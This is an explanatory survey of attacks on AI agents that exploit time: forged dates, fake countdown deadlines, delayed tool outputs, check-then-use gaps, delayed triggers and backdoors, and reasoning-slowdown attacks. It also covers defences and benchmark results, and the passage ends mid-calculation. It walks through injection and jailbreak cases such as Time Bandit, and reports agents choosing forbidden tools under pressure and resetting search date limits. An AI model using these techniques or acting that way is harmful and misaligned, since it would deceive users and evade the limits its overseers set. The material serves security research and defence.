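# Attacks on AI agents through time: forged timestamps, false deadlines, delayed tool outputs and later triggers

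## How an agent tells the time, and how time can be used against it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it observes something, chooses an action, carries it out through a tool or an interface, and observes again. People use agents to sort email, shop on the web, write software and watch markets, and most of these jobs depend on time. A price may hold for only a few seconds, an offer may expire on a certain date, and a harmless file may change after the agent reads it but before the agent sends it on. Attackers can exploit this dependence by misleading the agent about the date or time, changing when information reaches it, or altering something between when the agent checks it and when it acts. Some of these attacks contain no malicious instruction, unlike prompt injection, the best-known attack on agents.

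### The loop, and an email that hijacks it

A user might ask an agent to summarise the day's unread email. The language model at the centre of the agent can only produce text, so to read the inbox it writes a tool call, a short structured request that specifies a tool and what it should do. Software around the model runs the call and adds the result, called the tool output, to the model's context, which is the running text from which the model produces its next step. The model reads the messages, perhaps makes another call to open an attachment, and then writes the summary. The user's request, the developer's instructions and the contents of a stranger's email all end up in the same context.

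One of the messages might tell the agent to forward tax documents to an outside address. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) uses a case like this to explain prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into content that the agent processes. An agent that follows them works for the attacker instead of the user. Anthropic describes a variant in which the email carries its instructions in white text, which the model can read but the user cannot see. Calendar invitations, shared documents and web pages can also carry such text.

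In static prompt injection, the instructions take effect as soon as the agent reads them, whatever the time or the order of events. The attack is still static if the agent reads them long after they were planted. In one attack that OpenAI found with its own automated attacker, a malicious email sat in the inbox until the user asked for an out-of-office reply. The agent came across the email while doing this and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI's account mentions no other condition for the instructions to take effect.

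Developers train models to resist such instructions and scan incoming content with classifiers that look for adversarial commands. This combination works fairly well. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, Anthropic reported that a persistent automated attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attacks on the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. But these classifiers can only catch attacks that contain a command, so they would miss a false date on a news article or a correct price that arrives a minute late.

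### Where an agent gets the time

A language model has no clock. It receives text as an ordered sequence of tokens, or word fragments, but Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChronoState* that a token's position does not measure elapsed time. Two neighbouring messages look alike whether ten seconds or ten days separate them.

The model cannot time its own work either. According to *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), it has learned from training data how long tasks take people, and a developer can give it the current time, but it has no access to its own speed or to the time that passes while it generates text. It cannot deduce these, because the same 200 tokens of code may take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 on a consumer one. Across 68 tasks, GPT-5's median forecast of its own working time was about six times too long. After multi-step jobs that took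 ten minutes, GPT-4o estimated that they had taken 30 seconds.

The model therefore has to get the time from outside. One source is the system prompt, the standing text that software places before a conversation. Anthropic's *System Prompts* shows that Claude's web and mobile apps insert the current date there at the start of every conversation. These prompts do not apply to the API, the interface through which other developers build on Claude, so an agent built that way gets the date only if its developer arranges for it. An agent that runs overnight will also have yesterday's date in the morning unless its software updates it.

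Software can also stamp each message with the time it arrived, or offer the model a clock as a tool. Claude Code and Codex, the command-line agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, can both get the time from the machine they run on. An agent can also pick up dates and times from whatever else it reads, such as the publication date on an article, a banner announcing that a sale ends at midnight, or the times in a log file. The agent's operator controls the system prompt and can choose a trustworthy clock, but strangers write much of the other material the agent reads.

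When no live source is available, a model relies on its training data. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. The model was offline and its training data ended in 2024. According to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'*, it kept responding that the year was 2024 and treated news articles and search screenshots from 2025 as a trick. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that it accepted the date only once it had live information. Without a clock, the model could only weigh one text against another, and it rejected true evidence. For the same reason, a model can accept a forged date.

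*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured how much newer agents rely on written time cues. The researchers asked three agents (Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) how long their finished runs of 23 tasks had taken. With the session in view, Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues, along with the model's private reasoning, Sol was off by a factor of 5.38 and the other two by about 2.6. Much of that error came from short question-answering runs; on the remaining tasks, the agents were typically off by a factor of 1.4 to 2.0. Many of the agents had been searching their own transcripts for clock readings. The experiment removed cues but did not falsify any, so it measures dependence on written time, not how easily a false time would fool these agents.

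ChronoState comes closer to answering that question, though with a much smaller model. Siavoshian and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to choose actions such as refreshing a cache or waiting for a job to finish. The model received a text description of the situation and, separately, the elapsed time as a number. It chose correctly 93% of the time with the correct number and 55% with no time at all. When the researchers shuffled the numbers so that each case had another case's time, accuracy fell to 33%, lower than with no time, because the model followed whatever time it received.

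The argument for such a separate channel is that timestamps in a prompt can be missing, get lost in a long context, conflict with what a user writes, or be manipulated when they appear alongside untrusted text. However, a version of the model that the researchers trained on ordinary written timestamps scored 99%, and the separate channel is only as reliable as the system component that feeds it, which the study assumes is trustworthy. Siavoshian and colleagues recommend plain code outside the model for simple decisions, such as whether a cached result has expired.

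### Temporal blindness

An agent can be given the right time and still not use it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., Findings of ACL 2026) calls this temporal blindness. By default, an agent treats what it saw earlier in a conversation as still true, however long ago it saw it. The paper's dataset, TicToc, has 76 scenarios, up from 34 in the first version, *Temporal Blindness in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2025).

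In each TicToc conversation, the user asks for something, the agent calls a tool and reports the result, and some time later the user asks a follow-up question that the old result could answer. Whether the agent should call the tool again depends on the length of the gap and on how fast the information changes. A stock market order book is stale within seconds or minutes, while an airline's baggage policy may hold for months. The researchers gave each of 1,864 conversations three different gaps, averaging 3 seconds, 3 minutes and 3 hours in the fastest-changing settings and 3 minutes, 3 days and 3 months in the slowest. Human annotators then judged whether it was better to call the tool again or answer directly. The researchers compared the choices of 18 models with the human choices on the final set of 3,016 samples, using a score on which random guessing gets 50%.

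Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%. With timestamps, none got past 65%.

Models called tools both too rarely and too often. Without timestamps, the OpenAI and Qwen models mostly refrained from calling a tool, which exposes them to stale information, whereas Ministral-8B and Llama-3.2-3B called one on nearly every sample, including many where people saw no need. Adding timestamps made most models call tools more often whether or not the old result had gone stale, when it should have reduced calls where the result was still current. Cheng and colleagues also found that models called tools more often as conversations grew longer, even among samples with similar time gaps, which suggests that the models used the number of turns as a proxy for the age of the information. Fewer than 4% of the Qwen3 models' written reasoning traces contained a timestamp, which supports the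 same interpretation. Most models did no better when the message stated the elapsed time directly ("2 minutes passed"), and the few that improved gained only between 1% and 4%, so difficulty with subtraction does not explain the result.

A general reminder that the environment may change had almost no effect. A longer prompt with worked rules helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini a good deal but most other models very little. Training helped more than prompting. Five open models, none with more than 8 billion parameters, were trained on 50 of the scenarios using direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model toward the preferred answer in each pair. All five improved greatly on the other 26 scenarios, whose settings were not in the training data.

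These percentages measure agreement with people's preferences, which is not quite the same as being right, and o3 and o4-mini are old models by the standards of late 2026. But Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, who tested much newer agents, conclude from TicToc that access to the time is not enough, and their own results fit that conclusion. When asked to work for a set period, GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs and Fable 5.1 in only 4%, though both could consult a clock. In one run, Fable was asked to work for 75 seconds. It reasoned for ten minutes before first checking the clock, started counting from that point, and answered after fifteen minutes.

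How an agent is told the time also affects its behavior. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), negotiating agents closed nearly every deal when the limit was a number of turns. Under real-time limits, they often did much better if a message at each turn told them how much time was left. Because such messages evidently influence what agents do, attackers have a reason to forge them. Attackers can also exploit temporal blindness. If an agent does not check how old its information is, an attacker can give it outdated information without disguising the age.

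### Checking first, using later

Computer security has long called one version of this problem a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw. It arises when a program checks something, the thing changes, and the program then uses it as if it had not changed. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the classic example. A program with full administrative rights edits files on behalf of ordinary users. It checks that the user may write to the file with a given name, then opens the file by that name. Between those two steps, an attacker replaces the file with a link to one the user has no right to modify. The program follows the link and uses its own rights to write to the protected file.

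The check was correct about the file that was there at the time, but the name referred to a different object by the time it was used. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) describes the wider class of flaw in these terms and presents a way to search Unix programs for it. The method found a previously unknown case.

The surest remedies keep the file from changing between the check and the use, either by locking it before the check or by combining the two steps into one indivisible operation. Where neither is possible, MITRE advises shortening the interval, which makes the attack harder without removing the flaw, and checking afterwards whether the action did what it should.

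An agent's observation corresponds to the check, and its action to the use. The problem is worse for agents in several ways. A conventional program may leave an attacker a tiny fraction of a second, while an agent that looks at a screen commonly needs seconds to choose its next click. This observation-to-action gap gives a web page or another app ample time to change. The agent usually cannot lock the page it has looked at, because the page belongs to somebody else. The check is also informal. The model reads a page and settles on a plan, but no code records that the plan depends on the page staying the same. Researchers have since tested agents for this fault with tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agent security.

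### Four openings

The attacks in the following sections enter through four openings, and some use more than one.

**Claims about time** are dates, deadlines and statements about how long something takes that the agent reads and acts on. Such a claim may be false even when everything around it is true. An old article with a new publication date can pass for news, and an invented deadline can lead the agent to cut short a check it would otherwise have completed.

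**Order of arrival.** An agent bases its decisions on the tool outputs it has received so far, so an attacker who delays an output can change a decision without altering the output's content. If a trading agent receives a rumour at once and the correction a minute later, it may sell before the correction arrives.

**The gap between check and use.** An agent can read its target correctly and choose a sensible action, but the target changes before the action takes effect, so a click meant for "Cancel" hits "Pay" instead.

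In a **delayed trigger** attack, the attacker plants an instruction or behaviour that stays inactive until a condition is met, such as the user's next reply, a date or a scheduled run. The instruction may be in a document or in the agent's stored memory. It can be a particular problem in an always-on agent, which wakes on a schedule or an event without a new request from its user, because nobody may be watching when the condition is met. A developer or an intruder can also train the behaviour into the model as a backdoor.

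Two kinds of harm recur. In premature action, the agent acts before the facts or permissions that should govern the action are in place. In delayed action, it acts too late to serve its user, or is still waiting when the moment passes. In both cases, the user may have asked for the action itself, such as selling shares, and only the timing was wrong. This makes the harm hard to see in a log that lists what the agent did but not what it knew at the time. The gap between checking something and using it can also lead the agent to act at the right moment on the wrong object.

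Attackers differ in which openings they can reach.

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | Openings within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Author of a web page | The page's text and dates, and its behaviour while the agent has it open | Claims about time; the gap between check and use; delayed triggers in text |
| Provider of a tool | What the tool returns, how fast it answers, and how it behaves from one call to the next | All four |
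| Network intermediary, such as the operator of a proxy between agent and tool | When messages arrive and, without encryption, what they contain | Order of arrival; claims about time if the traffic is readable and alterable |
| App on the same device | Notifications, windows, and any shared files it may write to | The gap between check and use; claims about time |
| Trainer of the model | Training data or the model's weights | Delayed triggers, as backdoors |

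The web page's author needs the least access, since anyone can publish a page and wait for agents to visit. A model's trainer needs far more, but a backdoor leaves no suspicious text in the agent's context until the trigger appears. Encryption and digital signatures stop a network intermediary from reading or changing a message, but the intermediary can still delay it, and a message that arrives ten minutes late still carries a valid signature. The agent, or the software around it, can work out the message's age by comparing a signed timestamp inside it with a trusted clock.

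## Forged dates that make old or false content look current

A web page can state its date in hidden metadata, in a structured block written for search engines, or in a line of text under the headline. *Navigating the Shift* (2026), a comparison of Google with three AI answer engines, took the age of each source from fields like these. The site's owner controls all of these fields, so putting a new date on an old article takes very little skill. Many owners already do it for commercial reasons, because search engines often favour fresh pages. Even correcting a typo can reset a "last updated" line.

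A forged date can raise a page's rank in the search results an agent receives, and it can make the page more convincing than a competing page with an accurate date when the model reads both.

### What an invented date does to a ranking

In many search systems, a fast word-matching method picks out perhaps 100 passages, and a language model called a reranker then reorders them by relevance. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested seven rerankers for recency bias, a preference for content that merely looks newer.

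For each of 129 queries from two public test collections, the model first ranked 100 passages without dates. The researchers then added an invented publication date to the start of every passage. The passage at rank 100 got 1 January 2025, and each step up the ranking moved the date back one year, to 1 January 1926 at rank 1. The model then reranked the dated list ten passages at a time. If it ranked only by date, it would nearly reverse the original order.

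Fang and colleagues measured the disturbance as the mean absolute rank shift, which is the average number of ranks that passages in a list moved up or down. If the last passage in a list of five jumps to second place, it moves three ranks, the three passages it overtakes each drop by one, and the first stays put, so the mean shift is (3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 1.2. Averaged over all queries in a collection, GPT-4o had the smallest shifts, at 1.8 and 2.0 ranks, and Llama 3 8B (the version with 8 billion parameters) had the largest, at 5.0 and 5.3. The largest move by a single passage was 95 ranks, with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and every model moved at least one passage by 61 ranks or more.

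The top ten results also became newer, by 0.8 to 4.78 years on average. One rank equals one year in this design, so replacing only the passage at rank 10 with the one at rank 58 would produce a shift of roughly 4.78 years.

It is hard to know how much of this is bias. The top ten started with the ten oldest dates, so any passage that moved up into it made it newer, whatever the reason. Even a random reshuffle would make the upper part of the list newer and the lower part older, which is the pattern Fang and colleagues found. They report no second ranking without dates, which would have shown how much a model reorders its own list even without them.

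In their other, more direct experiment, they paired passages that human assessors had graded as equally relevant and asked four open models which was more relevant. They then dated the preferred passage 1980 and the other 2025. Llama 3 8B reversed its preference in 25% of pairs on average, Llama 3 70B in 21%, Qwen2.5 7B in 12% and Qwen2.5 72B in 9%. The larger model in each family reversed less often overall, but among highly relevant passages Llama 3 70B reversed more often than Llama 3 8B. This experiment also lacks a control, because the researchers never gave the newer date to the passage that the model already preferred. Some reversals may therefore come from the presence of extra text rather than its meaning.

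Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of control in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. Six models judged pairs of answers, with one answer labelled as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, and then judged them again with the labels swapped. A model that ignored the labels would choose the first answer equally often both times. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it carried the newer label. On creative writing, the difference ranged from 9 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 71 for Claude 3 Haiku. The models' written justifications seldom mentioned the date, and on the factual questions four of the six models never mentioned it. The preference for newer labels looks real, and users usually won't learn of it by reading the justifications.

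The test conditions in both studies are quite different from an attack on a working agent. Fang and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier, and dates going back to 1926, far older than a forger would need. A reranker also chooses once from the text it is given, whereas an agent can search again or open the original source.

### Smaller gaps and newer models

Dating an outdated note just one day later than the correct record may be enough to make a model act on it. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave models a current calendar entry that put a meeting in Room B and an outdated note that put it in Room A, then asked them to act. When the note was plainly old, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters almost never followed it. As the researchers made the note look more current, the 8-billion-parameter model went from never following it to following it every time.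 When they varied the note's date, label, source and position independently, dating the note later than the calendar entry raised the share of wrong actions by 56 percentage points in the largest model and 26 in the smallest. Nearly all of the rise came with the first day. Giving the note an official-sounding source added only 11 to 14 points.

In this experiment, larger models were more vulnerable to a newer date, the reverse of what Fang and colleagues found. Hu and Ramachandran suggest, but do not claim to have proved, that larger models read the dates more accurately and so act on them more consistently. The behaviour is partly reasonable, since a later note might well record a change of room, but the models were wrong to let an unverified date outweigh the calendar. The calendar entry was fixed text in the prompt, so the models could not query the calendar again.

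In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) studied a different case, in which the model reads one genuine document that has gone out of date. They took 50 pieces of official guidance with known end dates and asked the same question about each one twice, stating a current date before the end date in one prompt and after it in the other. Four open models with up to 72 billion parameters changed their answers only a little. When the prompt also gave the guidance's end date, Qwen2.5 72B switched its answer correctly in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

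Together, the two studies suggest that models readily use dates to choose between conflicting items but seldom use them to recognize that a single document has expired. This is close to the temporal blindness described earlier. An attacker may therefore not need to forge anything when the model has no newer document to compare. In a stress test by Ahmed and colleagues, one outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had given correctly without it.

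The evidence points to a much weaker effect in commercial search engines in daily use. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected about 158,000 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity and compared the pages they cited within the same website. Older pages received about 5% fewer citations for each standard deviation of age, though this result did not pass every robustness check. A close match between a paragraph and the question was associated with 15.5% more citations. The study is observational, so it did not change any page's date, and it concerns commercial questions, such as which home internet provider to choose. Still, it suggests that a new date will do little for a page that doesn't match the search queries the engine writes.

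False content can also look current because it is new. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested forecasting systems that search the news and estimate how likely an event is or how a share price will move. An attacker who knew only the question published one invented news report shortly before the forecast. The report contained no instruction to the model. When the researchers placed it directly in the context of a simple forecaster, five recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, reversed 74% to 82% of the stock forecasts that had contradicted the report. A genuine article in the same position changed forecasts about a third as often.

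Systems that searched more were more likely to find the false article. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from their published descriptions and let them search a fixed news archive. Their agents look for every related article, so they found the false one in 83% to 98% of runs, compared with 17% to 33% for the simple forecaster. They reversed 22% to 74% of opposing forecasts, depending on the system and the subject. No date in this experiment was false, so checking the article's date would not have caught it.

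A single stale or invented document can therefore badly mislead recent models. How much a forged date adds is less clear, because the tests that changed only the date used small or older models, while the tests on the newest models also changed the content.

### Hiding everything after a certain day

Old content also looks current when a search returns nothing newer. Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, built agents whose web search could return only results from before a chosen date. The agents had to restore missing words in the abstracts of papers about scientific breakthroughs. The researchers set the cut-off date before or after each paper's publication and scored how close the completed abstract was in meaning to the original, with 1 as a perfect match.

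The cut-off mattered most for the weakest model. For papers published in 2015, an agent built on GPT-3.5 scored between 0.66 and 0.78 depending on the cut-off date. The abstract scored 0.66 with its gaps unfilled, so the agent added almost nothing at the worst cut-off. GPT-4o stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. In one example, an agent had to complete an abstract about the Denisovans, an extinct group of humans, using only search results from before their discovery became known. It found nothing useful, concluded that the work was not yet known at the cut-off date, and relied on what the model had learned in training.

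In another test, the agents could choose among several search tools, each covering a different year. Instructions to reason step by step raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on the 2015 papers from 0.78 to 0.86 but lowered GPT-3.5's from 0.79 to 0.61. Agents tended to reset the date limit themselves, so the researchers had to forbid it. Resetting the limit may let an agent accidentally escape a legitimate restriction, but an agent can't reset a limit built into the tool.

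The study involved no attacker, and all its models date from 2024 or earlier. Still, it shows how a dishonest search provider could make a withdrawn safety notice or last year's price list look like the latest version without writing anything false. The provider would only have to leave out everything after a certain day. Capable models made up for the missing results in this study because they had probably learned about famous discoveries in training, but they could not do the same for a price that changed last week.

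### Giving the model the wrong date

An attacker might instead change what the agent takes to be today's date, which usually requires control of its clock or system prompt. Two studies from 2026 show that even an irrelevant change of date affects a model's output. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) ran nine open models on standard tests with every date in 2024. Accuracy differed between the best and worst dates by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on mathematics. The accuracy of GPT-5.1, tested over a single week, varied by up to 4 points.

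*The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) examined individual answers from six open models. Switching between two dates in 2024–2026 typically changed 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse, but the overall score moved by only about 2 points because most of the changes cancelled out. Two dates that a broken clock might show, 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000, did no more harm than randomly chosen ones.

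Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no date that was consistently better or worse across models or tests, so a forger could cause some errors but could not choose which. Zahran and colleagues did find harmful dates by searching nearly every possible day from year 0 to 9999. The worst date lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on one test by 36.5 points. They traced the losses in the two Llama models mostly to refusals that the date caused, although nobody had trained a date-triggered backdoor into the models. The other four models showed no statistically significant loss.

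These tests used questions whose answers do not depend on the date. It is more worrying when an agent has to decide whether an offer, a certificate or a medical guideline is still valid. The experiment by Ahmed and colleagues comes closest to testing this, and changing the date alone had little effect on the models. By contrast, a program that compares an expiry date with the clock will accept an expired document if the clock is set to a time before that date, so moving such decisions from the model to ordinary code makes it more important to protect the clock.

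Confusion about time has also helped users get around a model's safety rules. In January 2025, the CERT Coordination Center published a notice about a weakness in ChatGPT known as Time Bandit. A user could confuse the model about which period of history it was in and get answers on subjects that its rules should have blocked.

Intruders have also long forged the times on files and log entries. *SoK* (2026), a review of software that detects break-ins on computers, lists "timestomping", or altering a file's timestamps, among documented attack techniques. The detectors it covers are not language-model agents, but an agent that investigates a break-in using files with forged times would also start with a false order of events. It might blame a harmless update for damage done before the update ran. An agent that settles a dispute using the times on a chain of emails would face the same problem.

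### Which dates an agent can trust

Removing dates from everything an agent reads would end this kind of forgery but would also make the agent worse at its job. Earlier research cited in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) found that fresh search results substantially improve answers to time-sensitive questions. When medical advice is withdrawn or a court overturns a doctrine, an agent without dates has no simple way to tell the old rule from its replacement. A ranking method by Ahmed and colleagues that took account of dates reduced errors from outdated documents by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, but the gain depended on the dates being reliable.

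A search system's operator can record when the system first indexed a text, and a site owner cannot change that record. If the index already holds a three-year-old copy of an article, the operator can tell that a new date on the page is forged. The check fails if the original was never indexed, or if someone rewrites the article enough that the two copies no longer match. Platforms can likewise record when a document is uploaded. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) contrasts low-quality websites, which routinely falsify their page dates to improve their search ranking, with ResearchGate, a network for researchers that records the date when a paper is submitted. The study then used ResearchGate's dates to track a surge in apparently fake papers, so an accurate submission date does not show that a paper is genuine.

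Cryptography can protect a date after someone has recorded it. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a document store for agents in which every version carries a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content, the author, the edit time and the previous version's hash. If someone later alters an edit time, that version's hash and all the following ones stop matching. For photographs, *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends a check that displays only securely recorded information about an image's origin. If an attacker changes the capture time in ordinary metadata, the viewer sees no date. This is safer than showing a false date, but it does not help an agent that needs to know when the picture was taken.

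A more basic limit of signed timestamps is that they don't prove a text is new. An author's signature proves only that the author stated a certain date. A timestamp from an independent service proves that the text existed by then, which exposes anyone who tries to make a new document look old. But a forger can have an article from 2022 stamped today and receive a valid timestamp. To catch that, the agent needs a record of the earlier copy.

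Cross-checking against other sources does not depend on the date, but it takes a lot of computation and attackers can adapt to it. Zhang and Stadie combined two defences. One model filtered out passages that looked fabricated, while separate runs searched different parts of the archive and the system reported the median forecast. Together they stopped attacks that used four false articles, but sixteen altered copies of genuine news got through. They also discarded 39% of the genuine news, changed 29% of decisions when there was no attack, and needed 48 model calls, compared with one for the simple forecaster. Splitting the archive requires control of the search index, which a system that searches the open web does not have. *PURPOSE* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that false reports presented as recent developments defeated several methods for reconciling conflicting sources, although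 one method kept the attack's success rate between 8% and 23% with GPT-5.2.

Another approach is to decide in advance which sources may overrule which. In *LEDGER* (2026), a design for an agent's memory, a document can add a missing fact but cannot replace one from a more trusted source, even if the document is newer. The system keeps the conflicting value for audit and never shows it to the agent. If the calendar ranked above stray notes, a forged date on the meeting note would make no difference. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) adds that the system must establish a source's authority when it stores the information. If a document could gain that authority by describing itself as a correction, an attacker could add that description to a false document.

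Hu and Ramachandran's results support settling such conflicts before the model sees them. Telling the models to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes made things worse. Labelling each item with its origin and time brought the two larger models to 90% and 95% accuracy, but left the smaller two below 80%. When the researchers removed the outdated note, all four models chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Removing the outdated item works for a meeting room because the operator knows the calendar is the authority. Breaking news on the open web often has no authoritative record to check against, and a true first report and an invented one can carry the same date.

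## False deadlines and slowdowns: making an agent hurry or run late

An attacker who cannot forge a date or reset a clock can still change how long an agent spends on a decision. A false two-minute deadline on an offer may get the agent to buy before it has compared prices or asked its user. Other content can make the agent reason for so long that a real offer expires before it acts. An extra check protects the agent from false urgency but also uses up time, which can make it miss a real deadline.

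### Countdown timers and other urgency cues

Shops used false deadlines on people long before AI agents arrived. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), a crawl of about 11,000 shopping websites, found 393 countdown timers. The researchers called a timer deceptive if the offer remained valid after the timer reached zero, whether or not the timer restarted. *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* (2026) reports that 140 shopping sites had deceptive timers. Such timers are a dark pattern, an interface design that manipulates users into choices that benefit the site's owner. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which countdown timers and low-stock messages led people, especially older shoppers, to buy more.

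*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on agents. The researchers built 600 web tasks, each with one dark pattern, and ran every agent ten times on each task. Eighty of the tasks used urgency, their category for countdown timers, time-limited offers and low-stock messages. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of runs in which the agent did what the page's designer wanted.

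| Agent | Urgency tasks | All 600 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o | 70.8% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| o3, low reasoning effort | 50.0% | 59.6% |
| People | 22.7% | 31.0% |

When the researchers removed the dark patterns from the pages, the agents never took the unwanted action, so the patterns were the cause. Urgency worked more often than the average pattern on GPT-5 and the two Gemini agents, but less often than the average pattern on people.

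False urgency sometimes worked without making the agent hurry. In one task, the user wanted the best air fryer, and a pop-up warned that Air Fryer B would soon be gone. With an allowance of 256 reasoning tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash dismissed the pop-up as marketing and chose a different air fryer. With about 16,000 tokens, it also closed the pop-up, but later recalled the message, treated it as a possible sign of quality, and chose Air Fryer B.

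By contrast, all six agents in a smaller study resisted a false time limit. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave the agents one task for each of 16 dark patterns. This is weak evidence, because only one task used a false time limit and the agents' written reasoning rarely mentioned any manipulation. Tang and colleagues attribute much of the success to shortcuts, such as taking the first item with a reasonable price. An agent that does this might well buy the item with the timer if the shop listed it first.

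Newer models seem harder to sway. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 20 shopping tasks, each with exactly one best product, and ran each task three times at the model's low reasoning setting. The agent bought the best product in all 60 runs with no steering, and in 59 when rival products carried scarcity and popularity cues. Sponsored placement alone cut the number to 38. But the researchers deliberately left out false urgency, so the cues in this experiment were true. The tasks also had precise criteria, whereas a request for the "best" air fryer leaves more room for a pop-up to influence the choice.

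Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, added ten short messages to product pages, including an invented deadline that told the agent the product would be available only for the next hour. Together, the messages shifted people's choices by 9.9 percentage points. The 17 models generally reacted more strongly than people did, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of the deadline.

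All these experiments score the agent's final choice or action. They do not compare how many checks it made with and without a deadline, so they cannot show that false urgency makes an agent skip a check or confirmation. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly. Agents also cut their checks short when nobody is rushing them. Li and colleagues built a larger shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, and ran GPT-5.6 Sol there at its high reasoning setting with no time limit. With the steering switched on, it stopped at the first page and bought an inferior product in all 50 runs.

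### Time pressure and forbidden tools

A rushed agent might also break a rule. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave agents tasks that they could complete with either a safe or a harmful tool, both simulated. The instructions described the harmful tool's consequences and warned the agent not to use it. The safe tool then returned an error every time, while the researchers increased the pressure on the agent. Time was one of six kinds of pressure, which also included scarce resources and threats to the agent's survival.

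Every kind of pressure made models more likely to choose the harmful tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score under pressure, 79.0%, but this figure combines different kinds of pressure, so it does not measure the effect of time pressure alone.

Sehwag and colleagues treat the agent itself as the source of danger, and the pressure in their scenarios comes from the researchers, not an outside attacker. A deadline planted by an outsider might have a weaker effect, because an agent has much less reason to believe a stranger's pop-up than a deadline that comes with its assignment. The scenarios also blocked the safe route, whereas a false deadline on a web page usually leaves it open, and the agent can continue its check if it ignores the timer.

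### Making an agent think for longer

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and they write more when a problem looks hard. *OverThink* (2025) describes a slowdown attack that exploits this. The attacker puts a decoy problem into material the model will read, such as a web page, and the model works on the decoy as well as the user's question. The answer takes longer and costs more, but it is still correct, so the user has little reason to suspect an attack.

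The researchers measured the slowdown in reasoning tokens. The number of tokens rose by a factor of up to 27 on FreshQA (questions about current facts), up to 46 on SQuAD (reading comprehension) and up to 12 on MuSR (multi-step reasoning). It rose by a factor of up to 12.7 for coding agents and up to 2.7 for inputs that included images. The study used no more than 200 items in each dataset.

The attack is a form of prompt injection, but the extra work it gives the agent is harmless in itself. That may be why the usual defences (filtering, paraphrasing and prompt-injection guardrails) were all largely ineffective.

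*CODE* (2026) plants contradictions in the collection of documents a model searches, to prolong the model's reasoning. This is awkward for defenders because an agent also needs to reconcile conflicting sources to catch a forged date. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) applies the idea to robots that run on vision-language models, by placing text in the robot's surroundings. Only text that seemed to call for difficult reasoning reliably slowed the model down.

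Attackers can also slow a tool-using agent between stretches of reasoning. In *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), a malicious tool server draws the agent into a long series of exchanges while still letting it complete the task correctly. The attack raised the cost of a query by a factor of up to 658 and produced more than 60,000 tokens, often without alerting standard monitors. The tests ran in an emulator with prepared tool responses and only one tool at a time, so costs may differ in a working system. *Clawdrain* (2026) applies the same approach to OpenClaw, an agent that users can extend with installable "skills". Both attacks slow the agent by giving it extra work, whereas delaying a genuine tool output makes it wait.

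### When a slowdown makes an agent miss an offer

These studies mainly report token counts and costs. There appears to be no direct test in which planted content made an agent miss a real offer, but simple arithmetic shows when this would happen.

Suppose a travel site holds a fare for 60 seconds. The agent normally needs 12 seconds to book it: 2 seconds to load the page and click, and 10 seconds to reason. If the attacker's content multiplies the reasoning by a factor *s*, and the model produces tokens at a steady speed, the total time in seconds is

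2 + 10*s*

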